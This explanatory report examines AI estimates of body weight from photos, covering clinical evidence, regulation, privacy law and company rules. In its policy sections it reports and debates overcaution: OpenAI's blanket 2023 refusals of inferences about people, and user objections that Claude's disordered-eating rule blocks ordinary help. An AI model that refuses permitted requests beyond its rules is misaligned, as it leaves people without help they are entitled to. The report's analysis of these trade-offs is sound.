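The closest evidence on the effects of numbers themselves comes from research on scales and tracking apps. *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (Levinson, Fewell and Brosof, 2017) surveyed 105 people with eating disorders about the calorie-counting app. About three-quarters had used it, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. That is worrying, but people who are becoming ill also look for ways to count calories, so users can't easily tell whether the app made them worse or they downloaded it because they were getting worse.

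Long-term studies have the same problem. Pacanowski, Loth and colleagues (2015) followed adolescents into adulthood for *Self-Weighing Throughout Adolescence and Young Adulthood*. The young women who began to weigh themselves more often also tended to become more depressed and less satisfied with their bodies, but their unhappiness could have come first.

Trials avoid this problem by randomly choosing who will monitor themselves, and their results are much more reassuring. In *Daily Self-Weighing and Adverse Psychological Outcomes* (2014), Steinberg, Tate and colleagues assigned some of 91 overweight adults to weigh themselves every day during a six-month weight-loss programme. Those adults showed no increase in depression or binge eating compared with the others, and they ended up less dissatisfied with their bodies, perhaps because they had lost weight. Hahn, Kaciroti and colleagues (2021)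 asked some of 200 female students to count calories with an app for about a month and found no measurable effect on their mental health.

*What is the psychological impact of self-weighing?* (Benn, Webb and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of trials and other studies, found no overall link between self-weighing and mood, body image or disordered eating. It did find a small link with poorer psychological functioning, which includes self-esteem.

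Seeing their weight regularly seems to do most adults little harm. We can't conclude the same about vulnerable users, because trials tend to leave them out. Hahn and colleagues, for example, recruited only women at low risk of an eating disorder. The evidence about people with eating disorders comes mostly from surveys and clinical experience, which are weaker evidence than trials.

Two older experiments come closer to photo estimates, because the researchers deliberately gave people wrong information. For *The problem with weighing* (1996), Ogden and Evans weighed 74 people of average weight, then used a made-up chart to randomly tell them they were underweight, average or overweight. Mood and self-esteem got worse among those told they were overweight.

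McFarlane, Polivy and Herman (1998) made a scale read 5 pounds (2.3 kg) too high for some people and 5 pounds too low for others. Among people who habitually tried to restrict what they ate, those who saw the higher number felt worse about themselves and ate more in what they believed was a taste test. The false reading had no such effect on people who didn't habitually try to restrict what they ate.

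This is the best evidence that a wrong number can itself cause harm, and that the harm depends on who receives it. The scale's error was also small compared with errors in photo estimates. In the largest study of a specialised estimator, the average error was 7.3 kg, about three times the scale's, even with full-body photos like those in the estimator's training data. But people have good reason to trust a scale, and many would dismiss a chatbot's guess. The experiments also measured effects only within a single session, and most participants weren't ill.

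### Why some therapists show patients their weight

Seeing a number for their weight does not always harm people with eating disorders. In cognitive behavioural therapy for these disorders, the therapist usually weighs the patient openly about once a week and asks them not to weigh themselves at home. Some clinics instead use blind weighing, in which the patient stands with their back to the display and staff do not tell them the number. There is little trial evidence on which approach works better.

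Waller and Mountford argue for open weighing in *Weighing patients within cognitive-behavioural therapy for eating disorders* (2015). Many patients are convinced that a normal meal will make them gain a lot of weight. The therapist asks them to predict the change, and then they look at the scale together. When the predicted gain repeatedly fails to appear, the patient has a reason to doubt the belief. Patients who refuse to look could keep the belief, and this avoidance can maintain their fear, much as constant checking does.

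This is a real objection to shielding patients from every number, but it gives little support to photo estimates. A patient who fears gaining 2 kg in a week can test that fear with a scale. An estimate that is off by 7 kg can't test it, and may seem to confirm it. The therapist also limits how often the patient looks and teaches them to judge several weeks together instead of reacting to each reading, while a person alone with a phone can ask for another estimate a minute later.

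## When is an estimate from a photo useful?

Most people who want to know their weight can step on a scale, which is more accurate than any estimate from a photo. Such an estimate is useful mainly when nobody can weigh the person, or when the photo shows something a scale can't, such as where the person carries fat. In a few of these cases, a wrong weight could kill someone. But the tools that do well in either situation are mostly specialised and have information that a general assistant rarely has.

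### Drug doses in an emergency

Doctors calculate the doses of many drugs from body weight. For a stroke caused by a blood clot, for example, the usual dose of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase is 0.9 mg per kilogram, so someone who weighs 80 kg should get 72 mg. If staff estimate 64 kg, they will give 58 mg, which may not clear the clot. If they estimate 96 kg, they will give 86 mg, which makes dangerous bleeding more likely. Many of these patients can't stand on a scale or answer questions. In some studies, 70% to 85% of emergency patients couldn't give their own weight (Galoustian, 2024, *FAU Study Examines Accuracy of Adult Body Weight Estimates in the ED*).

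Researchers usually judge a weight-estimation method by whether at least 70% of its estimates fall within 10% of the true weight and at least 95% within 20%, the standard given in *Weight Estimation for Drug Dose Calculations in the Prehospital Setting*. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a method that just reaches the 70% mark is off by about 7.7% on average.

*The accuracy of total body weight estimation in adults* (Wells, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 42 studies. The table shows its figures for the four most accurate methods, plus a figure for staff guesses from *Accuracy of height and weight estimation by critical care staff*.

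| Source of the estimate | Within 10% of true weight |
|---|---|
| 3D cameras | 88.8% |
| The patient | 88.7% |
| A formula using hip and abdomen measurements | 77.5% |
| Family members | 75.0% |
| Critical care staff, by eye | 38.4% |

More than half of the staff's guesses were over 10% too low. In *The Accuracy of Visual Estimation of Body Weight in the ED*, Anglemyer, Hernandez and colleagues found a similar gap among 394 stable patients. Only 1.5% of the patients misjudged their own weight by more than 20%, while 13% to 17% of the guesses by doctors, nurses and paramedics were off by that much. Staff should therefore ask patients their weight whenever they can answer, although people who are underweight or obese report it less accurately.

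Unlike ordinary cameras, the 3D cameras in the table measure the distance to each point on the body, for example by timing how long infrared light takes to bounce back, so they avoid scale ambiguity. *Total body weight estimation by 3D camera systems*, by Wells, Goldstein and colleagues, reviewed 14 studies of these cameras. Every system with usable data got at least 78% of its estimates within 10% of the true weight. In studies that compared methods on the same people, the cameras were always more accurate than staff estimates and less accurate than people's estimates of their own weight. One system had an average error of 9.2% for underweight patients and 5.4% for those of normal weight, but only seven patients were underweight.

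These results may not hold up in a busy emergency department. None of the teams had properly tested its system on outside data or used it during real or simulated emergency care. Florida Atlantic University planned a randomised trial of whether 3D cameras reduce dosing errors, but the registry entry copied by Syfrah (2024) marks it as withdrawn, meaning it ended before anyone enrolled. Veeva lists a companion study with simulated patients as withdrawn too.

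An ordinary photo contains much less information. *Digital Scale* suggests emergency dosing as a use for its smartphone estimator. If someone measures the patient's height, the percentage error in weight is the same as the percentage error in BMI. The estimator's average error was 7.9% on photos like its training data. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 69% of estimates would be within 10%, just short of the standard. On unfamiliar photos, the average error was 13.4%, which would put about 45% of estimates within 10%, not much better than the critical care staff. Even 45% may be optimistic, because a patient lying on a stretcher under a blanket looks very different from a dieter standing in front of a mirror.

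Nobody seems to have tested ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini against this standard. A carer at home who needs a weight to work out a dose would do better to ask the patient, find a recent medical record or call a pharmacist.

### Children, and patients already in a scanner

Emergency staff often measure children with the Broselow tape, which converts length into weight. It seldom meets the 70% standard, because two children of the same length can have very different builds. Newer tapes that also take build into account, such as the PAWPER XL, generally meet it. Parents who know their child's recent weight are also a good source, according to *An algorithm to improve the accuracy of emergency weight estimation*, which advises against staff guesses and formulas based on age.

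Choi, Nah and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Artificial Intelligence-Based Mobile Application for Pediatric Weight Estimation*, tested a photo app on 1,335 children at a South Korean emergency department. The app estimated 51.2% of weights to within 10% of the actual weight and 77.7% to within 20%. The Broselow tape did about equally well, with 52.6% and 79.1%, and neither met the standard.

The app also relies on a technician to enter the child's age and sex and to judge whether the child looks thin, normal or overweight. It uses the photo to find the child's joints and measure the distances between them, so the photo mostly replaces a tape measure. The researchers left out children who were uncooperative or needed an emergency procedure, who are the hardest to weigh.

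Hospitals have a better image than a photo available when a patient needs a CT scan. Before the main scan, staff take a "scout" image, a quick X-ray overview that helps them position it. Many patients then receive a contrast agent, which makes blood vessels and organs easier to see and is often dosed by weight. In *A deep-learning method using computed tomography scout images*, Ichikawa, Hamada and Sugimori (2021) trained neural networks to estimate weight from scouts. The average error was 2.75 kg with chest scouts and 4.77 kg with abdominal ones. The estimates again tended to be too low for heavy patients, and those from abdominal scouts also tended to be too high for light patients.

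*Automated scout-image-based estimation of contrast agent dosing* describes a similar system with an error of around 4 kg. In that study, the weights patients reported were systematically lower than their measured weights, which could lead staff to give too little contrast. Estimating weight from an image is sensible here because the hospital already has the image and the patient has nothing extra to do.

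### Screening for metabolic disease

Google's PhotoScan offers some of the best evidence that a photo can add to what a scale shows. Its developers wanted to detect insulin resistance, which can begin years before type 2 diabetes, while fasting blood sugar still looks normal. They measured insulin and glucose in blood taken after a 12-hour fast, and counted people as resistant if insulin multiplied by glucose, divided by 405, was above 2.9.

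The developers used three groups of people. The first was the 35,323 UK Biobank participants, who had MRI scans but no phone photos. Software traced the outline of the body in each MRI slice, stacked the outlines into a 3D figure and drew that figure from the front and side. The developers trained the network to predict DXA measurements of body fat from these drawings.

The developers then trained it on phone photos of 677 adults, which they cropped and turned grey to look more like the drawings. To make the task harder, they recruited some muscular people and photographed people in different types of clothes. The average error in this group was 2.15 percentage points of body fat. In a final group of 132 people in the San Francisco area, whose photos weren't used in training, the error was 2.13 points.

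But PhotoScan receives sex, height and weight as well as photos. Zhou and colleagues report that a model given only sex, height, weight and age had an error of 3.44 points in the group of 677. The photos therefore removed a little over a third of the error, but much of PhotoScan's accuracy comes from things the user could measure at home.

The researchers then tested how well models using different kinds of information identified insulin resistance. They scored each model by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

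| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Basic data, such as age, sex and BMI | 0.692 |
| Basic data and a smartwatch's body fat estimate | 0.689 |
| Basic data and tape measurements | 0.737 |
| Basic data and PhotoScan | 0.760 |
| Basic data and a DXA scan | 0.773 |

The 132 people provided 195 sets of measurements, because some came twice, and 47 of these sets showed insulin resistance. The researchers set each model to wrongly flag one in five of the other 148 sets, or about 30. At that setting, the model using basic data detected about 19 of the 47 cases, and adding PhotoScan raised this to 29. About half of the flags from the model with PhotoScan would therefore be wrong, so it can help to decide who should have a blood test but can't replace the test.

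Measuring with a tape improved on the basic data about two-thirds as much as PhotoScan did. Only PhotoScan's improvement was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a benefit from the tape. A person at home can measure their waist instead of sending anyone a photo.

PhotoScan's estimate of total body fat also contributed very little once the model had the basic data, partly because BMI already provides much of the same information. The ratio of trunk fat to hip fat was about nine times as important. Body fat percentage, the figure people tend to ask an assistant for, was the least useful of PhotoScan's three outputs for this purpose.

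The study provides little evidence about using photos to follow someone's progress, because only 10 of the 132 participants lost 3% of their weight. Zhou and Metwally describe PhotoScan as a research prototype, and a general assistant without PhotoScan's training may do much worse.

### Checking weight before prescribing weight-loss drugs

Customers of an online pharmacy can usually state their weight, but some have a reason to lie. In the UK, people generally qualify for the newer weight-loss injections if their BMI is at least 30, or at least 27 if they also have a weight-related illness. Someone below these limits may overstate their weight to get the drug.

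The UK pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, updated its guidance on remote services in February 2025. According to 3DLOOK, a company that sells body-scanning software to pharmacies, the guidance requires prescribers to verify a person's weight, height and/or BMI independently instead of relying only on an online questionnaire. Some pharmacies also ask for photos, but a photo from someone's phone may be old, edited or of another person.

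Photos have become very easy to edit. 3DLOOK's chief executive, Katerina Galich, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to make her look 27 kg heavier in a photo, and both did so within seconds. ChatGPT widened her body and kept her real face, while Gemini made her body more believable but changed her face. She didn't test whether a pharmacist would accept either picture. 3DLOOK has an interest in making photo uploads look unsafe, but its pharmacy customers also told it they were worried about edited photos.

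The company's alternative is to have customers take the photos live in the pharmacy's app, so they can't submit older pictures, and to compare the estimated weight with the weight they reported. This should catch large lies more easily than small ones. A customer with a BMI of 28 who claims 30 is exaggerating by only about 7%, which is within the usual error of a photo estimate.

Shrinkage towards the average makes even large lies harder to catch. Suppose a customer with a healthy BMI of 24 claims to have a BMI of 30. If the software learned from dieters with an average BMI of 32 and its R² is 0.6, its expected estimate is 32 + 0.6 × (24 − 32) = 27.2. The claim is 6 points above the customer's true BMI but only 2.8 points above the estimate. A pharmacy would need to know how the software performs on people of healthy weight.

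Checking a scale reading is more accurate. A clinician can watch the customer weigh themselves on a video call, or the pharmacy can use a scale that sends its reading over the internet. The pharmacy could also ask for a photo of the scale with a random word beside it, as WayBetter did, though image generators may now be able to fake such a photo.

A pharmacy check can protect vulnerable users, because someone with anorexia might try to buy weight-loss drugs. It can also avoid some of the harms of giving them a number, since 3DLOOK has a setting that shows the estimate to the pharmacy but not to the customer. A general assistant can't offer the same protection because it normally gives its answer to the person who asked. It also usually can't confirm when someone took a photo or whether they edited it.

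### Looking for malnourished children

*Validation of anthropometric-based weight prediction equations among Ugandan adults* points out that clinics and aid workers in poor areas don't always have a suitable scale. Many have phones, so a photo would be very useful if it could show which children are dangerously thin.

The estimate would have to be accurate. Health workers compare a child's weight with the normal weight for children of the same height, and the World Health Organization's cut-offs for moderate and severe wasting are only about 8% of body weight apart. The South Korean app's average error was 12.4%, enough to put a severely malnourished child in the moderate group or even among the healthy children. Someone also had to enter into the app whether the child looked thin, which is much of what a screening tool is supposed to find out.

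The direction of the errors matters too. The Broselow tape and age-based formulas substantially overestimate the weight of underweight children because they give a typical weight for a child's length or age. *The accuracy of emergency weight estimation systems in children* describes the same problem with formulas in a population where HIV was common. A photo estimator that learned mostly from well-fed children would probably also overestimate underweight children's weight and so miss the children it was meant to find.

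A photo would also have to compete with a tape measure, which is very cheap and needs no weighing scale, battery or internet connection. Health workers can wrap the tape around a child's upper arm, and in children aged 6 months to 5 years, a measurement below 11.5 cm is a sign of severe malnutrition. The same measurement can improve a weight estimate. *A validation of the PAWPER XL-MAC tape for total body weight estimation* (Wells, 2019) used it together with length to estimate the weights of children in nutrition surveys from 51 low- and middle-income countries. This was a "virtual" test, which used measurements that survey teams had already taken to work out what the PAWPER XL-MAC tape would have shown.

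Field results are much harder to find for photo screening than for the arm tape, so there is little reason yet to replace the tape. A general assistant trained mostly on photos from richer countries seems an especially poor choice, because it could wrongly reassure a parent whose child needs urgent treatment.

### Describing people to blind users

Blind people can weigh themselves with a talking scale, but they can't see how they look in a mirror. In March 2023, OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, began testing an assistant that describes photos from a user's phone. The test grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision users to 16,000 by September, who together asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day.

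Testers repeatedly asked to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that a sighted person gets this information just by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester said how much it meant to hear descriptions of family members, some of whom had died.

OpenAI was concerned about privacy and prejudiced descriptions, but it decided the benefits justified building a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces and people without naming them. This reasoning is a good argument against a rule that an assistant must never mention anyone's body. If a blind user asks what they look like in a photo, a description that covers their hair and clothes but not their build leaves out something sighted people can see.

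These users rarely need a number. "You have a broad build, and the jacket is tight across your shoulders" is more useful for choosing clothes than an estimate of 92 kg, and the assistant can say it without working out the scale of the photo. A general assistant is well suited to giving such descriptions because users can ask about whatever matters to them, such as whether a shirt has come untucked.

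But mistakes are harder for blind users to notice. One tester reported that the system "very confidently" described a menu item that didn't exist. If a model describes a fat person as sloppy, a sighted user can look at the picture and disagree, but a blind user may have to rely on the description. Be My Eyes lets users check an answer with a human volunteer and tells them not to rely on the AI for health or safety. Blind people can have eating disorders too, so their requests can carry the same risks as anyone else's.

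### When the software counts as a medical device

In both the US and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A company's advertising and instructions are important evidence of that intention. Two apps could therefore give the same estimate of 75 kg, but only one might be a medical device.

US medical device law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, among other purposes, but not software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has a policy for low-risk wellness products, which lets an app offer to help people manage their weight. An app that claims to diagnose obesity or treat anorexia falls outside that policy.

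The law also exempts some software that advises doctors, but this exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. FDA guidance has treated even an ordinary photo as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose. A photo system that hospitals buy to calculate drug doses would therefore probably count as a device.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes a similar distinction. It covers software intended to diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease, but leaves out general-purpose software and lifestyle apps. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before its maker can sell it. The class is IIb if a decision based on the software could seriously harm someone's health, and III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. If Google sold PhotoScan in the EU as a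 screening test for insulin resistance, it would very likely have to be assessed this way.

Companies tend to describe their products cautiously. Zhou and colleagues say PhotoScan isn't a medical device and would need separate clinical validation and regulatory analysis before any real use for screening. 3DLOOK says its scans don't provide diagnoses and only support decisions made by qualified staff. OpenAI said in 2023 that the version of GPT-4V it had tested wasn't fit for any medical function.

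A general assistant that guesses someone's weight in an ordinary conversation probably isn't a medical device under either system, as long as its maker doesn't promote it for a medical purpose. This is true even if the user calculates a drug dose from the guess, although a hospital product built for the same calculation would need clinical evidence and regulatory review.

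## What do company rules and the law say now?

No major AI company appears to have published a rule on whether its assistant may estimate an adult's weight from a photo. The general rules of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly favour answering an adult who shows no sign of an eating disorder. Both companies are stricter when a user shows signs of one, and OpenAI is also stricter with teenagers. Data-protection law doesn't ban these estimates, but some laws treat them as health data, which matters most when the photo shows someone other than the user.

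### OpenAI's refusals in 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4V in September 2023, it made the model refuse requests for "ungrounded inferences" about people, which it defined as inferences that the user's image and text don't justify. Its examples were "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" OpenAI worried that such answers would be inaccurate or reinforce biases, and it built automatic tests of how reliably the model refused these requests.

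Weight doesn't fit this definition well, because a photo rarely shows how dangerous someone is but does show something about their build. For example, adding photos made Google's body fat estimates more accurate.

The definition also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Someone photographed in a firefighter's uniform is probably a firefighter, so even the question about a woman's job can have a grounded answer. Whether a weight estimate is grounded depends on how precise it is. A full-length photo with nothing to show scale may justify "you have an average build" or a wide range in kilograms, but it can't justify "you weigh 72.4 kg".

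OpenAI also had a reason to refuse that didn't depend on evidence, which was that a model could be equally accurate for every group and still do harm, depending on how people used it. After testing how well the model recognised people's gender, age and race, OpenAI added refusals for most requests about sensitive traits. It didn't test weight, but the same argument applies.

OpenAI called the refusals "a conservative approach" and hoped the model might later answer questions about people in low-risk contexts. ChatGPT has since begun to answer at least sometimes, as when it gave the man with the selfie a body fat figure. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also record a general change in September 2025 from refusals to "safe completion", which OpenAI expected to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent.

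### What OpenAI's rules imply for adults

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and ranks its instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. A model can set aside the lowest-ranked instructions, called "guidelines", when the context suggests that the user wants something else. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as it can at this level to avoid being paternalistic.

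The most relevant guideline, on personal comments, is that the assistant shouldn't volunteer remarks about sensitive matters such as a user's appearance, but should answer helpfully and respectfully if the user explicitly asks for them. An adult who sends a selfie and asks for a weight estimate has made an explicit request.

OpenAI also wants the assistant to reduce the harm from mistakes, such as giving a wrong medication dose, by expressing uncertainty and giving people the information they need to decide for themselves. For most adults, a wrong weight estimate is this kind of mistake, so the Model Spec seems to favour giving a range and saying that it is uncertain. This protects vulnerable users less, because even a correct number can harm them.

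OpenAI says its August 2026 update to the Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes could apply to weight estimates from photos. For example, someone who sends two photos and asks "how much have I lost since March?" assumes that they have lost weight, and the photos may not support that.

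The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, and the company acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models didn't fully follow it yet.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and lists body image and disordered eating among the subjects that need extra care. Fox News reports that the limits for teenagers still apply when they present a request as fictional or educational, and that OpenAI's examples include refusing a request about an extreme change in appearance.

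OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, a set of policy proposals, says AI systems shouldn't reinforce harmful body ideals through appearance ratings, body comparisons or restrictive diet coaching. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) keeps the guidance against ratings and diet coaching but leaves out body comparisons, without explaining why.

A teenager who asks "am I fatter than my sister?" is asking for a comparison that the original blueprint rules out. "How much do I weigh?" is harder to classify, because a weight estimate isn't itself a rating or a comparison. But a teenager can easily turn it into one by checking it against a BMI chart or asking the same question about a friend's photo.

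OpenAI launched the current version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that OpenAI moves users into it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can receive notifications related to eating disorders, although OpenAI limits what it shares. Teenagers also see reminders not to upload private or sensitive images. OpenAI's example is a photo of handwritten maths notes, so it isn't clear how the reminder works for a mirror selfie.

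Some adults will also get the stricter treatment, because OpenAI applies more protective settings when it is unsure of a user's age, as it can be when someone uses ChatGPT without logging in. Two adults could therefore get different answers about the same photo because only one had logged in.

OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes in general terms how the model treats adults and teenagers differently. It balances safety, helpfulness and autonomy for adults, while for teenagers it adds protections against harmful topics and encourages them to seek support offline. In August 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, was still asking how well the protections worked in practice. OpenAI has begun to publish test results for users under 18, including results on eating disorders, but its announcement doesn't mention tests with photos of bodies.

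### A filter for other companies' apps

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made safety policies to developers whose apps use AI models outside ChatGPT. One of the policies is called "Harmful body ideals and behaviors".

Each policy is a long prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, a free OpenAI model that classifies content. The developer gives the model the policy along with a message or reply, and the model picks one of the policy's labels. The developer decides what happens to content with each label. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* suggests filtering content immediately or reviewing it later, and supplies test examples so that developers can check the effect of their changes to a policy.

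This could catch a reply that praises a teenager for being thin. But OpenAI built the classifier on text-only models, so it can't process the photo. A reply telling a dangerously thin girl that she looks about average would seem harmless from the text alone.

OpenAI describes the policies as a starting point and says they don't include all of its internal rules. Developers can change the policies or not use them.

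### Claude's instructions

Anthropic publishes the system prompts (the instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts) for Claude's apps. *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) contains one from 9 November 2026. Opus 4.8 is a generation older than Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but people can still choose it.

Anthropic tells Claude to help by default and to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Claude shouldn't decline a request just because it is uncomfortable. It should therefore normally give an estimate when an adult who shows no warning signs asks what they weigh from a photo.

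Claude should also try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, so replying only "What has got you thinking about your weight?" would go against the prompt. It shouldn't speculate about a user's motives or mental state unless the user asks. But it has some room to check on users, because Anthropic wants it to make sure in ambiguous cases that they are approaching things in a healthy way.

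If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Anthropic instructs Claude not to give precise guidance on nutrition, diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation, including numbers, targets and step-by-step plans. This applies even to numbers that would help someone set a healthier goal, because such details could encourage the disorder.

A user might mention that they haven't eaten for two days and, ten messages later, send a photo and ask what they weigh. Read literally, the rule doesn't stop Claude from answering "about 55 kg", because that describes a body and doesn't tell anyone what to eat. But Anthropic's reason for the rule also applies to this number, since the user could immediately try to get below it. Claude also has a broader instruction not to facilitate unhealthy approaches to eating. Withholding the estimate would probably follow the intent of its instructions, but Anthropic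 hasn't said so.

Anthropic does mention weight in its rules on children's medicines. If someone says an over-the-counter medicine is for a child but gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both, then look up the product's label rather than give a dose from memory. This rule doesn't apply when a healthcare professional is asking as part of their job. It doesn't provide for estimating the child's weight from a photo, which seems right given how inaccurate the South Korean app was.

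The published prompt is only part of what Claude receives. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) found that Anthropic adds unpublished instructions for features such as memory and web search. According to the Opus 4.8 prompt, the company may also send Claude an "image_reminder" when a classifier or another condition triggers it, but the prompt doesn't include the reminder's wording.

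The prompts also change between models. According to a summary Willison published, Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 drops Fable 5's explicit instructions not to invite users to keep talking. That could matter for someone who compulsively asks for reassurance, although Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.1 to avoid such invitations without being told.

None of this necessarily applies to other companies' products that use Claude. Anthropic's *System Prompts* says that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which developers use to connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic found in tests that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt than through the API without a prompt. A fitness app that uses Claude could therefore respond less carefully than Claude's own app, unless its developer adds similar instructions.

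Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, so it has no close equivalent of ChatGPT for Teens. If a user seems to be younger anyway, Claude's instructions are to keep the conversation suitable for their age.

### Objections to the disordered-eating rule

The rule is fairly new. Willison compared the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 with the previous one and found that the newer prompt was the first to mention disordered eating by name.

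Some users disliked the change. One asked whether Anthropic would keep adding a section for every bad human behaviour. Another argued that the rule was worse than excessive safety labels, because people can ignore a label that doesn't apply to them but Claude can't ignore its instructions. This user considered such rules annoying at best and said that at worst they make the tool less useful.

Others defended the rule, arguing that counting calories is ordinary advice for most people who want to lose weight, so a model without the rule might well give that advice to someone with an eating disorder.

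The rule applies only after a user shows signs of disordered eating, which weakens the complaint about labels. Most people who ask about calories will never trigger it. But Claude has to decide what counts as a sign, and it can get this wrong. For example, if someone mentions fasting for religious reasons, Claude could refuse to discuss a running schedule for the rest of the conversation.

One commenter also expected Anthropic to train later models to follow the rule and then delete it from the prompt. The models would behave the same way, but users could no longer read the rule.

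### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large companies' published rules are less specific about bodies. Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app shouldn't give instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders. This would cover a request for a starvation diet, but not a curious adult's request for a weight estimate.

Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss disordered eating with teenagers. Its acceptable use policy for Llama models forbids developers from inferring private or sensitive information about people, including health information, without a legal right to do so. A developer could reasonably read this as covering an estimate of a stranger's BMI. The rule is less of an obstacle when a user asks about a photo of themselves.

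Microsoft dealt with a similar question before chatbots became popular. In 2022 it announced that it would retire tools that inferred emotions, gender, age and some other characteristics from faces. The list didn't include weight. Microsoft made the change partly because people could use the tools to stereotype or discriminate.

xAI's acceptable use policy, as it stood in 2025, consisted mostly of broad prohibitions, such as seriously harming people or violating their privacy, and had no rule about body size.

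These companies revise their rules often. None of the versions described here would clearly stop an assistant from giving an adult with no warning signs an estimate of their own weight.

### When a weight is health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including health data and biometric data used to identify people. A company may process such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a consumer chatbot, the most likely one is the person's explicit consent.

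A weight estimate is unlikely to count as biometric data under the GDPR, because that category covers data that can identify one particular person, and millions of people weigh 75 kg. A photo counts only if software processes it in a way that allows identification, as face recognition does.

Whether the estimate counts as health data is less clear. The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status. In 2015, before the GDPR applied, European data-protection authorities said in guidance that a raw measurement can be health data if someone could use it to draw conclusions about a person's health, and that such conclusions count even when they are wrong. "Your BMI is about 31, which is obese" is therefore probably health data, even if the user's BMI is really 27.

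Whether a photo counts as health data depends on what the company does with it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that video footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically health data, but becomes so if the operator analyses it to learn about the person's health. By the same reasoning, a full-length photo sent with the question "does this jacket suit me?" wouldn't normally be health data, but the same photo sent with "am I obese?" probably would be.

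The EU's highest court has also read these categories broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation, and that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself. In 2024 it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. Neither case involved weight, but the rulings make it harder to argue that a photo estimate is too indirect or uncertain to count as health data.

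The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring that the data can identify anyone. It bans systems that use such data to deduce certain things about individuals, including their race, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not their weight or health.

### When it is health data in US states

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. It generally doesn't protect a photo that someone sends to a chatbot for their own purposes, so state laws matter more.

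Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closest to covering photo estimates. It protects information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future health status. This information expressly includes bodily measurements and health information that a company infers from other data with an algorithm or machine learning. An estimated BMI fits this definition well. A clear photo of a face may also count as biometric data if software could extract an identifying template from it.

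Nevada's law is narrower than Washington's because it covers only data that a company uses to identify someone's health status. A company that guessed a user's weight to recommend a shirt size would therefore have a stronger argument in Nevada that the law doesn't apply. California treats information that a company collects and analyses about someone's health as sensitive, and lets people tell the company to limit its use.

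Illinois has the best-known biometric privacy law in the US, partly because it lets people sue companies for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. It requires written permission before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, but it excludes photographs and physical descriptions, explicitly including weight. The law therefore doesn't cover the estimate "75 kg", but it might cover the method used to produce it. A system that measures the distance between someone's pupils to set the scale of a photo could be scanning their face geometry, even if it reports only a weight.

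### When the photo shows someone else

A user can agree to have an assistant analyse their own body, but they usually can't agree for a friend. Under Washington's law, a company may collect health data without separate consent if it needs the data to provide a service requested by the person the data is about. The company can therefore rely on Ana's request when she asks what she weighs, but not when she uploads a photo of Ben and asks what he weighs.

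The GDPR leads to a similar result. It doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so Ana probably isn't breaking it by asking about Ben in a private chat. But that exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the assistant. If the estimate is health data, the company needs an exception that applies to Ben, and Ana can't give explicit consent for him. Ana can also lose her exemption if she posts the estimate on a public website.

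An assistant often can't tell whose photo it has received. Even if the user asks "How much do I weigh?", the photo could be of a colleague.

Clayton Zellmer, who didn't use Facebook, sued its owner, Meta, under the Illinois law because the site had analysed his face in photos his friends uploaded. A federal appeals court didn't accept that the law protects only a company's own users, but it ruled against him in 2024 because the numbers Facebook had calculated from his face couldn't identify him. A company might be able to use the same defence if its assistant used face measurements only to estimate weight.

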